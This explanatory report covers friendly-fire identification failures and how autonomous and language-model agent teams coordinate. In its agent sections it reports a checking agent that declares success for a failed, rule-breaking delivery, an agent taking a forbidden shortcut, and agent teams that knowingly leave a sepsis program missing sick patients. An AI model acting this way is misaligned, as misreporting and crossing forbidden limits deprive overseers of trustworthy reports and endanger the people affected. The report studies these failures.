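On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The airliner was climbing on its normal route from Bandar Abbas to Dubai while the cruiser was fighting Iranian small boats. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reconstructed the events from the ship's data tapes.

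At first the airliner had two track numbers, because the cruiser Vincennes reported it over the data link as 4474 and the frigate USS Sides reported it as 4131. Vincennes's software correctly matched the two, kept 4131 and dropped 4474. About three minutes later the British destroyer HMS Manchester joined the link and used 4474 for a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles away. An operator on Vincennes then called up 4474 for five seconds, which would have given him data on the distant aircraft instead of the airliner.

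The reused number was a real hazard, but nobody has established that it caused the disaster, although a common explanation is that it misled the crew. The investigation does not report that the captain or his advisers confused the two aircraft, and it concludes that no track crossover problem occurred. It bases that conclusion on the fact that no two aircraft had the number 4131 at the same time, which does not rule out that someone was confused after looking up the old number.

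The IFF error is much better documented. An operator set his equipment to receive replies from the area around Bandar Abbas airport, where the airliner had just taken off. He left the setting unchanged for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew towards the ship. During that time he received a Mode II reply with a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The reply probably came from a military aircraft on the ground, since atmospheric conditions that day carried radio signals unusually far. He attributed it to the airliner and reported a possible F-14, and the label spread through the control room. The ship's computer had no Mode II reply on record for that track.

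One officer called out that the aircraft might be commercial, and the captain raised his hand to acknowledge him. Other crew members then reported that it was descending, although the computer showed it climbing throughout. Navy medical specialists told the investigators that stress had probably affected the crew's judgment, and that one coordinator seemed to have unconsciously fitted the data to the F-14 report. The captain decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after he became aware that the aircraft might be a threat.

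The two ships had agreed on a track number for the aircraft but not on what it was. On Sides, some of the crew identified it as an Iranian airliner. One sailor recalled that he and a colleague told the officer directing the ship's weapons, but the officer did not recall hearing it. The captain of Sides judged the aircraft no threat, partly because it would not pass close to his ship, and turned his attention elsewhere.

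### Patriot batteries in Iraq, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot air-defence batteries shot down an American and a British aircraft, killing three crew. In a third incident, a Patriot system mistakenly tracked a US fighter, which bombed the radar, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, found that the Patriot units had misclassified aircraft as a ballistic missile and as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars.

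The board identified three weaknesses. Mode IV IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many earlier exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. The batteries also received too little information from other units, because the links and the ability to match tracks from different sensors were "simply not there". Even a battery's closest connection, to its own battalion headquarters, was sometimes weak. Finally, Patriot operated largely automatically, and the Army had trained operators to trust its software.

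Automation suited the task the Army had deployed Patriot for. The batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and the board counted eight successes and one probable success. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for every missile. If IFF had failed on 1 per cent of those flights, about 410 friendly flights and nine enemy missiles would have given no reply, so about 98 per cent of the objects that did not reply would have been friendly. Speed and flight path would distinguish most of the friendly flights from missiles, but a very small error rate in those checks could still be fatal.

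The board recommended giving operators more control, supported by new software, displays and training. It also warned that the data were often insufficient to determine exactly what had gone wrong, so it is unclear how much each of the three well-established weaknesses contributed to each shootdown.

### USS Gettysburg, 2024

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American F/A-18 Super Hornets that were returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed one jet after both crew members had ejected. The second passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet. The cruiser's crew had mistaken the jets for anti-ship missiles fired by the Houthis, the Yemeni movement that had been attacking ships in the area.

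The Navy's investigation, described in TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, found that both main sources of identification were unreliable. Link 16 had failed repeatedly in the hours and days before the shootdown. The IFF system sometimes displayed old data or failed to match its replies to tracks shared with other ships. The crew also had less radar data than usual, because the radar plane overhead had a fault and Gettysburg had limited its own radar coverage while a helicopter landed.

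The operators on duty had no warning that the cruiser's IFF system was malfunctioning, so they did not know that this was why the jets' replies were missing. The Washington Times (2025) reports that they had taken over in a shift change while the jets were returning, and that the jets appeared on their screens as unknown contacts. Other data should still have shown them that the aircraft were friendly.

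Others in the strike group had better information, but nobody resolved the conflicting identifications in time. Military Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) recounts that the group's legal officer saw "blue tracks", the marking for friendly aircraft, on what others had identified as a missile. Then someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes.

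U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) emphasises the lack of joint training and cohesion. Gettysburg coordinated air defence for the group but had operated with it on only seven of the previous 45 days, and had not helped plan that day's strike. The investigators nevertheless concluded that the captain's decision to fire was wrong given all the information available to him. The Navy found that the IFF software problem affected other ships too. Officials told TWZ that the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, the combat system that Gettysburg and many other warships use.

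### Kuwait and the Strait of Hormuz, 2026

Much less is known about the two incidents of 2026. On the night of 1 March (US Eastern time), three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait during the war with Iran. All six crew members ejected safely. US Central Command said that "Kuwaiti air defenses" had shot the jets down by mistake and that the cause was under investigation (Ryan, *Three U.S. F-15Es Downed in Kuwait; All Aircrew Recovered*).

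In early accounts, surface-to-air missiles were the suspected cause. The Wall Street Journal then reported that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot had fired three missiles at the American jets, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot* (2026). The newspaper relied on three people familiar with the initial findings, and Reuters could not verify their account, as Zougla's *Μαχητικό αεροσκάφος του Κουβέιτ κατέρριψε κατά λάθος τα τρία F-15 των ΗΠΑ* notes. Central Command declined to comment on whether Kuwaiti aircraft were involved. Its phrase "air defenses" could mean either a fighter or a ground battery.

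Valduga (2026), in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, reports that by September the US Congress's research service was listing all three jets as friendly-fire losses. Kuwait has accepted responsibility for shooting them down, but no published investigation explains what fired or why the Kuwaitis failed to recognise the jets. The Wall Street Journal's sources said that Kuwaiti forces were on edge after a deadly Iranian drone strike shortly before. That could plausibly have contributed, but it does not show where identification failed.

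On 4 December another US aircraft shot down an American F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz. The pilot ejected and was rescued by an unmanned boat, CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* reports. Two days later Central Command attributed the loss to "incorrect targeting", the Pentagon's new term for "friendly fire". *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) cites an unnamed official who confirmed that American forces had fired on the jet. The finding is preliminary, and Central Command is still investigating. It has not disclosed which type of aircraft fired, what weapon it used, or whether IFF, a data link or a person failed.

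The Vincennes case is a good reason to wait for the details. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Admiral William Crowe, then the highest-ranking US officer, first announced that the airliner had been diving outside its usual air corridor. The investigation found that the airliner had been climbing inside the corridor.

### Weaknesses that autonomous teams would share

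An autonomous team could easily repeat Gettysburg's mistake if its software stored "no reply" and "IFF not working" as the same value. Each vehicle can guard against this simply by testing its equipment on its teammates. If A sends an IFF question to B, C and D, whose positions it knows, and none of them replies, A's equipment is probably at fault. A can then warn the others not to rely on its identifications. Unlike a tired crew at a shift change, the software can run this test every minute and attach the result to every report.

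Lost contact is harder to deal with. If a ridge blocks contact between A and C for ten minutes, A has only C's last reported position. At 20 metres per second, C could be anywhere within 12 kilometres of that position, so the report hardly helps A recognise C when it returns. Jamming would therefore make it harder for team members to identify each other as well as to coordinate. A visual marking might help at short range, but an opponent could copy it. The safest default is to treat a returning vehicle as unknown and withhold fire, although this gives an attacker more time to approach.

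During a partition, two groups could also give the number 207 to different objects. Once the groups reconnect, a vehicle might apply the message "207 is friendly" to the wrong object. Engineers can largely prevent this by adding a label for the vehicle that assigned the number, as in A-207, and never reusing a number during a mission.

Sending only a label between vehicles is also risky. If several members pass on the same label, it may look like several separate judgments, the same double counting that distorts position estimates. On Vincennes, the label "F-14" spread without the doubtful IFF reply behind it. Vehicles should send the evidence and its origin along with the label. If A later discovers that a reply came from a different aircraft, every member can then recalculate the labels that depended on it. This requires more radio capacity, which may be scarce when the team most needs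 it.

### Could machines identify better than crews?

The Vincennes investigation contains the strongest evidence that software could identify aircraft better than a human crew. The ship's computer had the correct altitude and had not recorded the misleading Mode II reply. The investigators concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's data. Software doesn't get frightened in a gun battle or forget what happened before a shift change, and it can check every aircraft's altitude several times a second. It would also have given the captain more time to think, since he was directing a fight against small boats while his crew gave him conflicting reports.

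In his endorsement of the investigation, however, Crowe thought it unlikely that the altitude reports alone had decided the matter. He also argued that without the F-14 label the aircraft would still have been "unidentified assumed hostile", and that the crew would probably have acted the same way. Standing orders required crews to treat every track from Iran as an assumed enemy until they had identified it. Aegis could measure an aircraft's movements but could not identify its type, so people had to judge what it was.

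Both arguments seem right, but they apply to different steps. Automation would probably have prevented the false report that the airliner was descending. It would not have corrected a rule that treated lack of information as a reason for suspicion, and software might have applied that rule more consistently than people did. To do better, a program would have to give weight to evidence that an aircraft is harmless, such as a steady climb along an airway while transmitting a civilian code. It would also need current flight schedules, and the investigators found that US ships in the Gulf had too little information about civilian traffic.

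The main evidence against relying on automation is the Patriot shootdowns, in which operators had learned to trust software that was poorly suited to skies full of friendly aircraft. One compromise is to require the software and a person to agree that an aircraft is hostile before anyone fires. If each wrongly labels one friendly aircraft in 100 as hostile, and their errors are independent, both would mislabel only one in 10,000. But if each also misses 5 per cent of real attackers, requiring agreement raises the share of missed attackers to almost 10 per cent. The errors are also unlikely to be fully independent, because the person and the software would use many of the same sensors and the person may defer to the software.

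A fair comparison would give crews and software the same recorded contacts, including airliners, faulty transponders and real attackers, and count both false alarms and missed attackers. None of the five incidents provides such a comparison. The present evidence makes a good case for using machines to take measurements, remember information and check equipment, but a much weaker one for using them to infer what an unfamiliar aircraft intends to do.

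### Fleets from several makers and allies

Identification gets harder when a team's vehicles come from different makers. The makers may use different clocks, position references and limits for merging tracks, which makes the false track beside the convoy's drone more likely. Their labels may not match either. If one maker's software uses "unknown", "assumed hostile" and "hostile" while another's has only "unknown" and "hostile", a translation program might turn "assumed hostile" into "hostile". It would be safer to translate it as "unknown" and pass on the reasons for suspicion separately.

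The number of combinations to test also grows quickly as a team adds types of vehicle. Six types make 15 possible pairs, and an update to one type can affect five of them. With a common message standard, engineers can first test each type against the standard, but they still need to test the vehicles together. The US Air Force will face this problem with its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, whose airframes and software come from several companies.

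Working with allies adds political and legal obstacles. Governments have to agree to share the encryption keys that make the best IFF codes trustworthy, and they may refuse to share the data behind an identification. In 2003, up to 22 of the roughly 60 Patriot fire units came from four coalition nations. One of the Defense Science Board's briefings covered both a ban on moving data into and out of the war zone and US regulations that limited the matching of tracks.

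Buying compatible equipment may not be enough either. If the Wall Street Journal's account of the Kuwait shootdown is correct, an American-made jet shot down three other American-made jets. Allies therefore need to rehearse together, using the codes, data links and software versions they will use in operations. The rehearsals should include faults such as a dead transponder. Gettysburg had trouble recognising aircraft from its own strike group after operating with it for seven days out of 45. An allied team that first meets during an operation would have even less practice together.

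## How teams coordinate through learned policies and language models

Engineers wrote the bidding, formation and avoidance rules described so far by hand. These rules work well in situations the engineers foresaw, but a team on a long mission will meet combinations of problems that nobody planned for. Developers therefore also use learned policies, where training produces the rules for choosing actions, and language-model agents, where a large language model plans and acts through software tools. Both can respond to situations that no hand-written rule covers. However, policies trained together can fail badly with an unfamiliar partner, and language-model agents can lose part of an order as they pass it along. Most measurements of language-model teams come from coding and office tasks, so they are only indirect evidence about military teams.

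### Why hand-written rules run out

Suppose engineers give the four convoy escorts two rules. A vehicle closes the gap if the one ahead drops out, and it stops if it loses contact with the leader. Each rule is sensible, but they conflict if A, the leader, goes silent behind a bend. B, the vehicle behind A, is then told both to close the gap and to stop, so the engineers need a third rule to decide which takes priority. With ten conditions that can each be present or absent, such as jamming, a low battery or an unknown vehicle nearby, one escort can face 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and two escorts together can face more than a million. Most of these need no special treatment, but engineers can't check them all to find the ones that do.

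In reinforcement learning, engineers specify a goal instead of the behaviour. A program tries actions in a simulator, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its policy so that actions followed by high rewards become more likely. It may find a good response to a silent leader without anyone having written one. The engineers still have to define the reward correctly. If the reward depends only on how soon the escorts arrive, the escorts may learn to leave a slow truck behind.

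### The decentralised decision problem

Researchers describe the task of such a team as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, defines it by these parts:

- a set of *n* members
- the possible states of the world, and how likely each one is at the start
- the actions open to each member
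- the probability of each next state, given the present state and everyone's actions
- the observations each member can make, and their probabilities
- one reward for the whole team, which depends on the state and everyone's actions
- the number of steps, *H*, or a discount that gives later rewards less weight.

In the convoy, the state includes the position of every vehicle and obstacle, but B observes only what its own sensors pick up. If a blocked road delays the trucks, all four escorts lose the same reward, no matter which missed the obstacle.

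Each member needs a policy that specifies what to do after any history of observations and actions. The latest observation is often not enough, because an empty road ahead means something different to B if A was there ten seconds ago. The solution is the set of policies, one for each member, with the highest expected total reward.

The simplest way to find the best set of policies would be to compare every possible set. If each member has |*A*| actions and |*O*| observations, its policy has to cover *N* = (|*O*|^*H* − 1)/(|*O*| − 1) histories, and the team has |*A*|^(*nN*) possible sets of policies. The table gives the numbers for members with only two actions and two observations each.

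| Steps | Histories per member | Sets of policies, two members | Sets of policies, four members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 16,384 | 268 million |
| 5 | 31 | 4.6 × 10¹⁸ | 2.1 × 10³⁷ |
| 10 | 1,023 | about 10⁶¹⁶ | about 10¹²³² |

Planning is difficult both because there are so many possible plans and because team members have different observations. A central controller that received every observation would also have a huge number of possible plans, but it could work backwards from the last step, choosing the best joint action for each set of observations separately. Members with different observations can't do this, because B's best action depends on what C will do, and C's action depends on observations that B has not seen. B's choice after one history of observations therefore depends on C's choices after every history that C might have had.

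*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) proves that decentralised decision problems are, in general, extremely hard to solve. The proof uses a puzzle in which two players each see one square of a huge grid and have to name a tile for it, without knowing which square the other has. They avoid a penalty only if their tiles would fit together, so the only safe method is to work out a consistent pattern for the entire grid beforehand. Finding such a pattern is known to be extremely hard, and a method that solved every decentralised decision problem would also solve this puzzle.

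It follows that no algorithm can solve all cases in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. In the worst case the time is probably doubly exponential, meaning that the exponent grows exponentially. These limits apply even to a team of two. For teams of three or more, they apply even if the members' observations would together reveal the whole situation. Exact solutions are therefore unrealistic for a military team, so developers settle for policies that do well in training.

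Coordination is far easier if every member sees everything. Each can then calculate the same plan and carry out its own part, as robots did when they used the distributed Hungarian method to divide tasks.

### Training with full information

The most common approach is centralised training for decentralised execution. In the simulator, the training program can use the position of every vehicle, including those that some team members can't see. After training, each vehicle keeps only a policy that runs on its own observations, so it can use the policy without radio contact, which helps when signals are jammed.

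Value decomposition networks, one of the methods Amato describes, show how this works. For each member *i*, a neural network learns a score *Q*ᵢ for every action *a*ᵢ, given the member's own history *h*ᵢ. The training program assumes that the scores add up to the expected total reward of the team:

*Q*(**h**, **a**) ≈ Σᵢ *Q*ᵢ(*h*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ)

After each step, the training algorithm compares the sum of the vehicles' scores with the reward the team received plus the estimated value of what comes next, and adjusts all the networks to reduce the difference. On the mission, each vehicle picks the action with its own highest score. Because the scores are added, these separate choices also produce the highest sum.

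A sum can't represent every kind of teamwork. Suppose escorts A and B have to check both sides of a road for obstacles, and the team gets 10 points if they take different sides and nothing if they take the same one:

| | B checks left | B checks right |
|---|---|---|
| **A checks left** | 0 | 10 |
| **A checks right** | 10 | 0 |

If the pair tries all four combinations equally often, the closest sum is 5 for every combination, and neither vehicle has a reason to prefer a side. In practice, chance can break the tie. If A happens to go left and B right more often early in training, the scores for those actions rise and the pair settles on that arrangement. A more flexible method, QMIX, replaces the sum with any function that rises when a member's score rises. Amato notes that QMIX should also fail when a member's best action depends on what another does at the same moment.

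### Crediting one member for a joint result

When a team shares one reward, it is hard to tell which members earned it. Suppose a team of four aircraft receives one point for each new square it photographs. A, B and C each photograph a new square, while D photographs one the team had already covered. All four receive 3 points, so training reinforces D's useless choice along with the useful ones. In a larger team, each member's own contribution is a smaller part of the reward it learns from.

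*Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* describes a remedy called a difference reward, which compares the actual result with the result if one member had taken a default action instead. *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2017) writes it as

*D*ᵃ = *r*(*s*, **u**) − *r*(*s*, (**u**⁻ᵃ, *c*ᵃ))

where *r* is the reward in state *s*, **u** is everyone's actions, **u**⁻ᵃ is the actions of everyone except member *a*, and *c*ᵃ is the default action. If the default is to do nothing, D's difference is 3 − 3 = 0 and A's is 3 − 2 = 1. The simulator would have to run once more for every member to get these numbers, so the paper trains a central "critic", a network that estimates the value of joint actions, and calculates the comparison from its estimates.

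*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) applies a similar idea to language-model agents by estimating how the joint result changes when one of them is removed. Such comparisons can mislead when two members do the same job. If A and D photograph the same new square at the same time, removing either one doesn't change the result, so both get zero credit, even though the square would have gone uncovered if both were removed.

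### When the partner is a stranger

The two escorts on the road can follow either of two equally good conventions, with A checking the left side and B the right, or the reverse. Suppose two companies each train a pair of vehicles, and by chance the first pair learns "A left, B right" and the second learns "A right, B left". Each pair scores 10 with its own partner. If the armed forces then combine the first company's A with the second company's B, both vehicles check the left side and the score is 0. Neither policy is faulty on its own, so no test of the original pairs would reveal the problem. If each convention is equally likely to emerge, half of all such mixed pairs will fail, and the average score across all mixed pairs will be 5.

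Miscoordination is a failure in which team members share a goal but their actions do not fit together. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) measured it in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and exchange a limited number of hints. The maximum score is 25. Programs that had trained together averaged 23.97, but when paired with programs that had trained separately by the same method, they averaged 2.52. One program used a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", while its partner took that hint to mean "play your second card".

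The researchers' remedy, other-play, prevents programs from relying on arbitrary conventions by shuffling the colours differently for each player in each training game, so a private code based on a particular colour no longer works. This raised the average score with separately trained partners from 2.52 to 15.32. Adding a training task in which the program predicts whether a card is playable raised it to 22.07, without lowering the score with familiar partners.

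Twenty members of a board-game club also scored higher with an other-play program, averaging 15.75 with it and 9.15 with an ordinary one. The ordinary program had averaged almost 21 with separately trained copies of the same design, so its score with similar software was a poor guide to its score with people.

Other-play can't solve the road example by itself, because shuffling left and right removes the only difference between the two conventions. It may also leave several equally good policies, and separate designers may choose different ones. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) adds a rule for breaking such ties consistently. For the escorts, the companies could agree in writing that the vehicle with the lower serial number takes the left side, but it is harder to deal with conventions that nobody knows the policies have learned.

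A military team can have this problem even if all its vehicles come from one company. If engineers retrain the policy in two of four vehicles, the new version may have different conventions from the old one, so they should test the two versions together as well as each with copies of itself.

### Flight tests of learned controllers

The best-known military flight tests of a learned controller involved a single aircraft. In a DARPA contest in August 2020, a program trained by reinforcement learning beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights. DARPA and the US Air Force then moved to a real jet, the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16. Learned controllers first flew it in December 2022, and in September 2023 it flew practice dogfights against a human-piloted F-16. Safety pilots sat in the X-62A, and DARPA said they did not have to take over during the dogfights.

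The controller had learned which manoeuvres to choose, while engineers had programmed the safety limits and the flight-control software that carried out the manoeuvres. This arrangement is related to run-time assurance, in which a simple monitor takes over from a complex controller. Engineers still had to do a lot of programming, and DARPA counted more than 100,000 changed lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights.

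These flights are good evidence that a policy trained in simulation can fly a real fighter. They provide little evidence about learned teamwork, because the aircraft had no partner to coordinate with. The formation flight under Hivemind in October 2026 involved coordination, but public accounts describe the manoeuvres without specifying which parts of the software were trained. Those accounts therefore don't establish that the flight tested a learned team policy.

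### From a commander's sentence to a plan

Language models can take instructions without an engineer first translating them into a reward or a formula. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes a language-model agent as a model inside a software loop that plans a step, acts through a tool, observes the outcome and repeats. The report warns that such agents can make up answers, lose track of long tasks and react strongly to small changes in wording. They do best in programming, where errors show up quickly. Long-range planning is harder because there is often no correct answer to check a plan against, and early errors affect every later step.

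When an operator uses a language model to command vehicles in plain language, several agents may handle the same order. For example, a commander might say, "Get water and medicine to the clinic before dark, and stay off the river road," and four agents would process the order in turn.

| Agent's job | What it passes on | What has been lost |
|---|---|---|
| Interpret the order | "Deliver supplies to the clinic by 20:00, avoiding the river road." | Which supplies to bring, and that it gets dark at 19:30 |
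| Plan the tasks | "Check the north road. Load a truck with water. Drive to the clinic by 20:00." | The medicine, and the reason for using the north road |
| Assign them | To the truck: "Take the water to the clinic by 20:00." | The ban on the river road |
| Check the result | "All tasks completed." | Any comparison with the original order |

Each message is a reasonable summary of the one before. If the north road is blocked, the truck's software may choose the river road, since nothing in its instructions forbids it. The checking agent would then report success for a truck that arrived after dark, without medicine, by a route the commander had forbidden. Attaching the commander's exact words to every message would make these errors easier to catch, provided the last agent checks the result against those words instead of the task list. Some ambiguities would remain, such as whether "before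 dark" means the truck has to arrive by then or be back by then.

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), which deals with agents that keep their information private, classifies similar failures, including "scope distortion" and "delegation without integration". The lost medicine is probably an example of scope distortion. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that later agents in a forecasting chain gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier agents' evidence had any substance. Letting agents criticise each other's forecasts does not reliably prevent errors, because in another case the discussion led the group to abandon a correct minority view.

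### Drafting operations orders

A military version of this process exists for training exercises. *Towards AI-Assisted Generation of Military Training Scenarios* (Hans, Ustun and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that the University of Southern California developed with the US Army University. It drafts part of an operations order, the document in which a headquarters tells its units what to do, for an exercise set in a fictional conflict.

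A central agent, the orchestrator, divides the work into questions and sends each to a helper agent with data on one subject, such as the map or the purpose of each unit. The orchestrator can ask again if an answer looks inconsistent. The researchers also decided how much a person should do at each stage. The software offers options for a person to choose from in some parts, drafts others for a person to check, and writes the rest alone. For example, a person needs to check the predictions of where units will be on a given day, but the software can turn those predictions into the paragraphs on movement without a check.

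The paper prints the generated paragraphs beside an expert's, and the differences are serious. In the expert's version, the 25th Infantry Division attacks eastward, crosses a river and seizes two objectives on the far side. The generated version names the same objectives but leaves out the river crossing, and the division stops west of the line where the expert's attack begins. It also omits the expert's dates for moving another division forward. A staff that planned from the generated text might not bring bridging equipment. The fluent text and correct military terms make the missing crossing easier to overlook, and the omission is in a part that the designers had classed as fully automatic.

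Hans and colleagues nevertheless say the result demonstrates feasibility and accuracy. It shows that the agents can produce a document of the right kind, but without a numerical score the claim of accuracy is weak. The paper also doesn't trace where the crossing was lost. It may have been missing from the helper agents' data, or the orchestrator may have dropped it while writing.

In *Orchestrating Intelligence* (Ustun, 2025), the agents often confused directions when the terrain was described in words, and full map images contained too much detail. The researchers partly fixed this by adding a helper agent that draws a simple map with only the features the orchestrator requests. The paper acknowledges that the models still confused directions at times, had trouble producing exact coordinates and sometimes gave answers that were technically workable but not what the user wanted. The system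 ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and a current model would probably make fewer such errors.

### How often language-model teams fail

The larger measurements come from outside the military. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied teams of language models doing coding, mathematics and general office-type tasks. Experts examined 150 records of the teams at work and sorted the failures into 14 types. They agreed closely on the labels, with a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A language model then helped label more than 1,600 records from seven software frameworks.

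The 14 types fall into three groups: faulty system design, agents working at cross purposes, and poor checking of results. All three could affect the relief order, for example if no agent is assigned to compare the result with the commander's words. The study also found that teams of agents often did little better than simpler systems on popular tests. It used older models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, so its list of failure types is probably more useful today than its failure rates.

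#### When the order changes

In *When the Plan Changes*, Kim, Agichtein and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a team receives a new order partway through its work. They simulated a relief operation, which is closer to a military task than coding is, but the simulation has no real terrain or radio. Three agents begin by repairing a water network. They then receive an authorised notice to deliver bottled water instead, while a ban on using a protected shortcut stays in force.

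The researchers recorded separately whether an agent had received the notice, acknowledged it, adopted the new goal, passed the notice on and started the new work, since an agent can reply "Understood" and carry on with the repair. They also constructed three runs with identical summaries. In each, the mission failed, no required task was finished and one agent had acknowledged the notice. In the first run, the agent that had acknowledged the notice kept doing the old work. In the second, an agent did the old work because it had never received the notice. In the third, an agent tried to take the forbidden shortcut. Each failure needs a different remedy, so an operator who saw only the summary could easily choose the wrong one.

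Coordination also takes time. Agents following a simple hand-written script completed 24 of 36 test missions within 18 steps, and 34 when allowed 36 steps. A better script, which forwarded the notice before doing anything else, completed 35 within 18 steps. Most of the first script's failures to finish within 18 steps therefore came from avoidable delays rather than impossible missions.

A small language model, a four-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, did much worse. It correctly acknowledged, adopted or forwarded a notice whenever it was asked to do only one of these, and it rejected untrusted notices in every test. Asked to do all three in sequence, it acknowledged the same notice three times. It also failed to complete the mission when the order did not change, so its failures after a change can't be blamed on coordination alone.

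The researchers then gave the model extra help, including a list of its open tasks, until it could complete unchanged missions. With this help, it completed one of four new missions in which the order changed. After they added a general reminder to coordinate, it completed none. With a rule that made it send the notice to both teammates before doing any other work, it completed all four. The rule mattered because both teammates needed the notice. In one mission, the agent without the rule sent its first message a step earlier than the agent with it, but one teammate never received the notice.

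This demonstration was small, with one language model and two scripted agents on each team. Messages that entered the network also survived if their sender disconnected, which no battlefield radio can guarantee. Still, the remedy that worked was a hand-written rule. Language models may handle unforeseen orders, but designers can still use fixed rules for duties that never change, such as telling every teammate about a new order.

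#### When nobody is responsible for the whole

Dividing work can also make agents less careful about its overall effect. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. In one software task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. It could not meet both targets, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people. Treating 27 at $4,000 each and discharging the rest at $500 each would cost an average of $1,445 per patient.

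The teams gave up more safety than the single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team caught a share of sepsis cases about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and only about one point with the less capable Sonnet 4.6. But a better model does not always make the gap larger. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points. Testing one agent, or a team on a different task, is therefore a poor way to predict how a team will behave.

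The researchers attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Programmers in a team often kept to their own module and did not test the complete program. When they discovered that it would miss sick patients, they were less likely than a single agent to fix it. In the sepsis task, differences in testing the program, discovering the fault and fixing it accounted for 84 per cent of the single agent's advantage. That figure may be somewhat too high, because the language model that labelled these behaviours was told how each run ended, although it had to support every label with a quotation. In the news task, these behaviours explained the gap consistently for only one of the five models.

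Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help, even when reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Teams did best when the manager wrote a document of safety requirements for the whole system and made one programmer responsible for meeting them, with permission to change any file. This brought the teams close to the single agent in most tests, though one model still fell eight points short in the news task. A similar arrangement worked best in a third set of tests, on writing consulting proposals.

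A military planning team could copy this by giving one agent the commander's order in its original wording and the authority to stop or correct any part of the plan. This is a reasonable inference, but these studies did not test it on a military task, and all the models came from one company. It would also concentrate the checking in one agent. If that agent misreads the order, the others may take its approval as proof that the plan is sound. Agents can also copy bad behaviour from one another.

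## How one failure spreads through a team

A team should be able to lose a member and carry on, which is why vehicles reassign tasks and close gaps in a formation. But the links that let members share work and information can also pass faults between them. In a cascading failure, one fault, such as an overloaded radio, a late reaction, a false report or a bad example, causes further faults in other members. In a common-mode failure, several members fail at once from a shared cause, such as the same software flaw, without a fault spreading between them. Remedies exist for all of these, but some conflict. For instance, mixing different software protects a team against shared flaws but makes coordination harder.

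### Overload

Suppose five aircraft relay a search team's radio traffic. They split 80 units of traffic equally, so each carries 16, and each can carry up to 20. If one crashes, the other four carry 20 each, which is their limit, and every message still gets through. If a second crashes, the remaining three would each have to carry about 26.7. If relays shut down when overloaded, all three shut down, and the team loses its entire network after only two crashes.

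Three relays sharing a load of 80 units can fail one at a time. If the weakest shuts down first, the other two must carry 40 units each, and if one of those fails, the last must carry all 80. Repeated messages add to the load. If the three relays can deliver only 60 of the 80 units, and the senders repeat the missing 20 along with the next 80, the load rises to 100 units in the next round and 120 in the one after.

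An operator who checks only whether messages arrive would see nothing wrong after the first crash, although the team has used up its reserve. Relays should therefore report their spare capacity as well. After the second crash, three relays can carry only 60 units, so the quickest remedy is to drop a quarter of the traffic. Designers have to decide before launch which messages to drop first, for instance video before position reports. The senders have to hold these messages back, because a message that a relay discards has already used radio time.

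Designers can also give each relay more capacity from the start. For the team to survive the loss of two relays, each one needs a capacity of 26.7 units, of which it would normally use only 60 per cent. The larger radio adds weight and uses more battery power.

Reassigned tasks can overload vehicles in the same way. If software gives all of a lost vehicle's tasks to one neighbour, that neighbour may run out of battery and leave even more tasks to the next.

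### Disturbances that grow along a line

Suppose the lead vehicle of a long convoy slows down briefly. The vehicle behind reacts a moment later, when it is already too close. To restore the gap, it has to slow down more than the leader did, and the third vehicle then responds to this larger change. If each vehicle makes the disturbance 10 per cent larger, it is 1.1²⁰ ≈ 6.7 times as large after 20 vehicles. At a convoy speed of 20 metres per second, a slowdown of 3 metres per second at the front would bring the 20th follower to a standstill. If each vehicle made the disturbance 10 per cent smaller, only 12 per cent of it would be left after 20 vehicles. Engineers call a convoy string stable if disturbances shrink as they pass along it.

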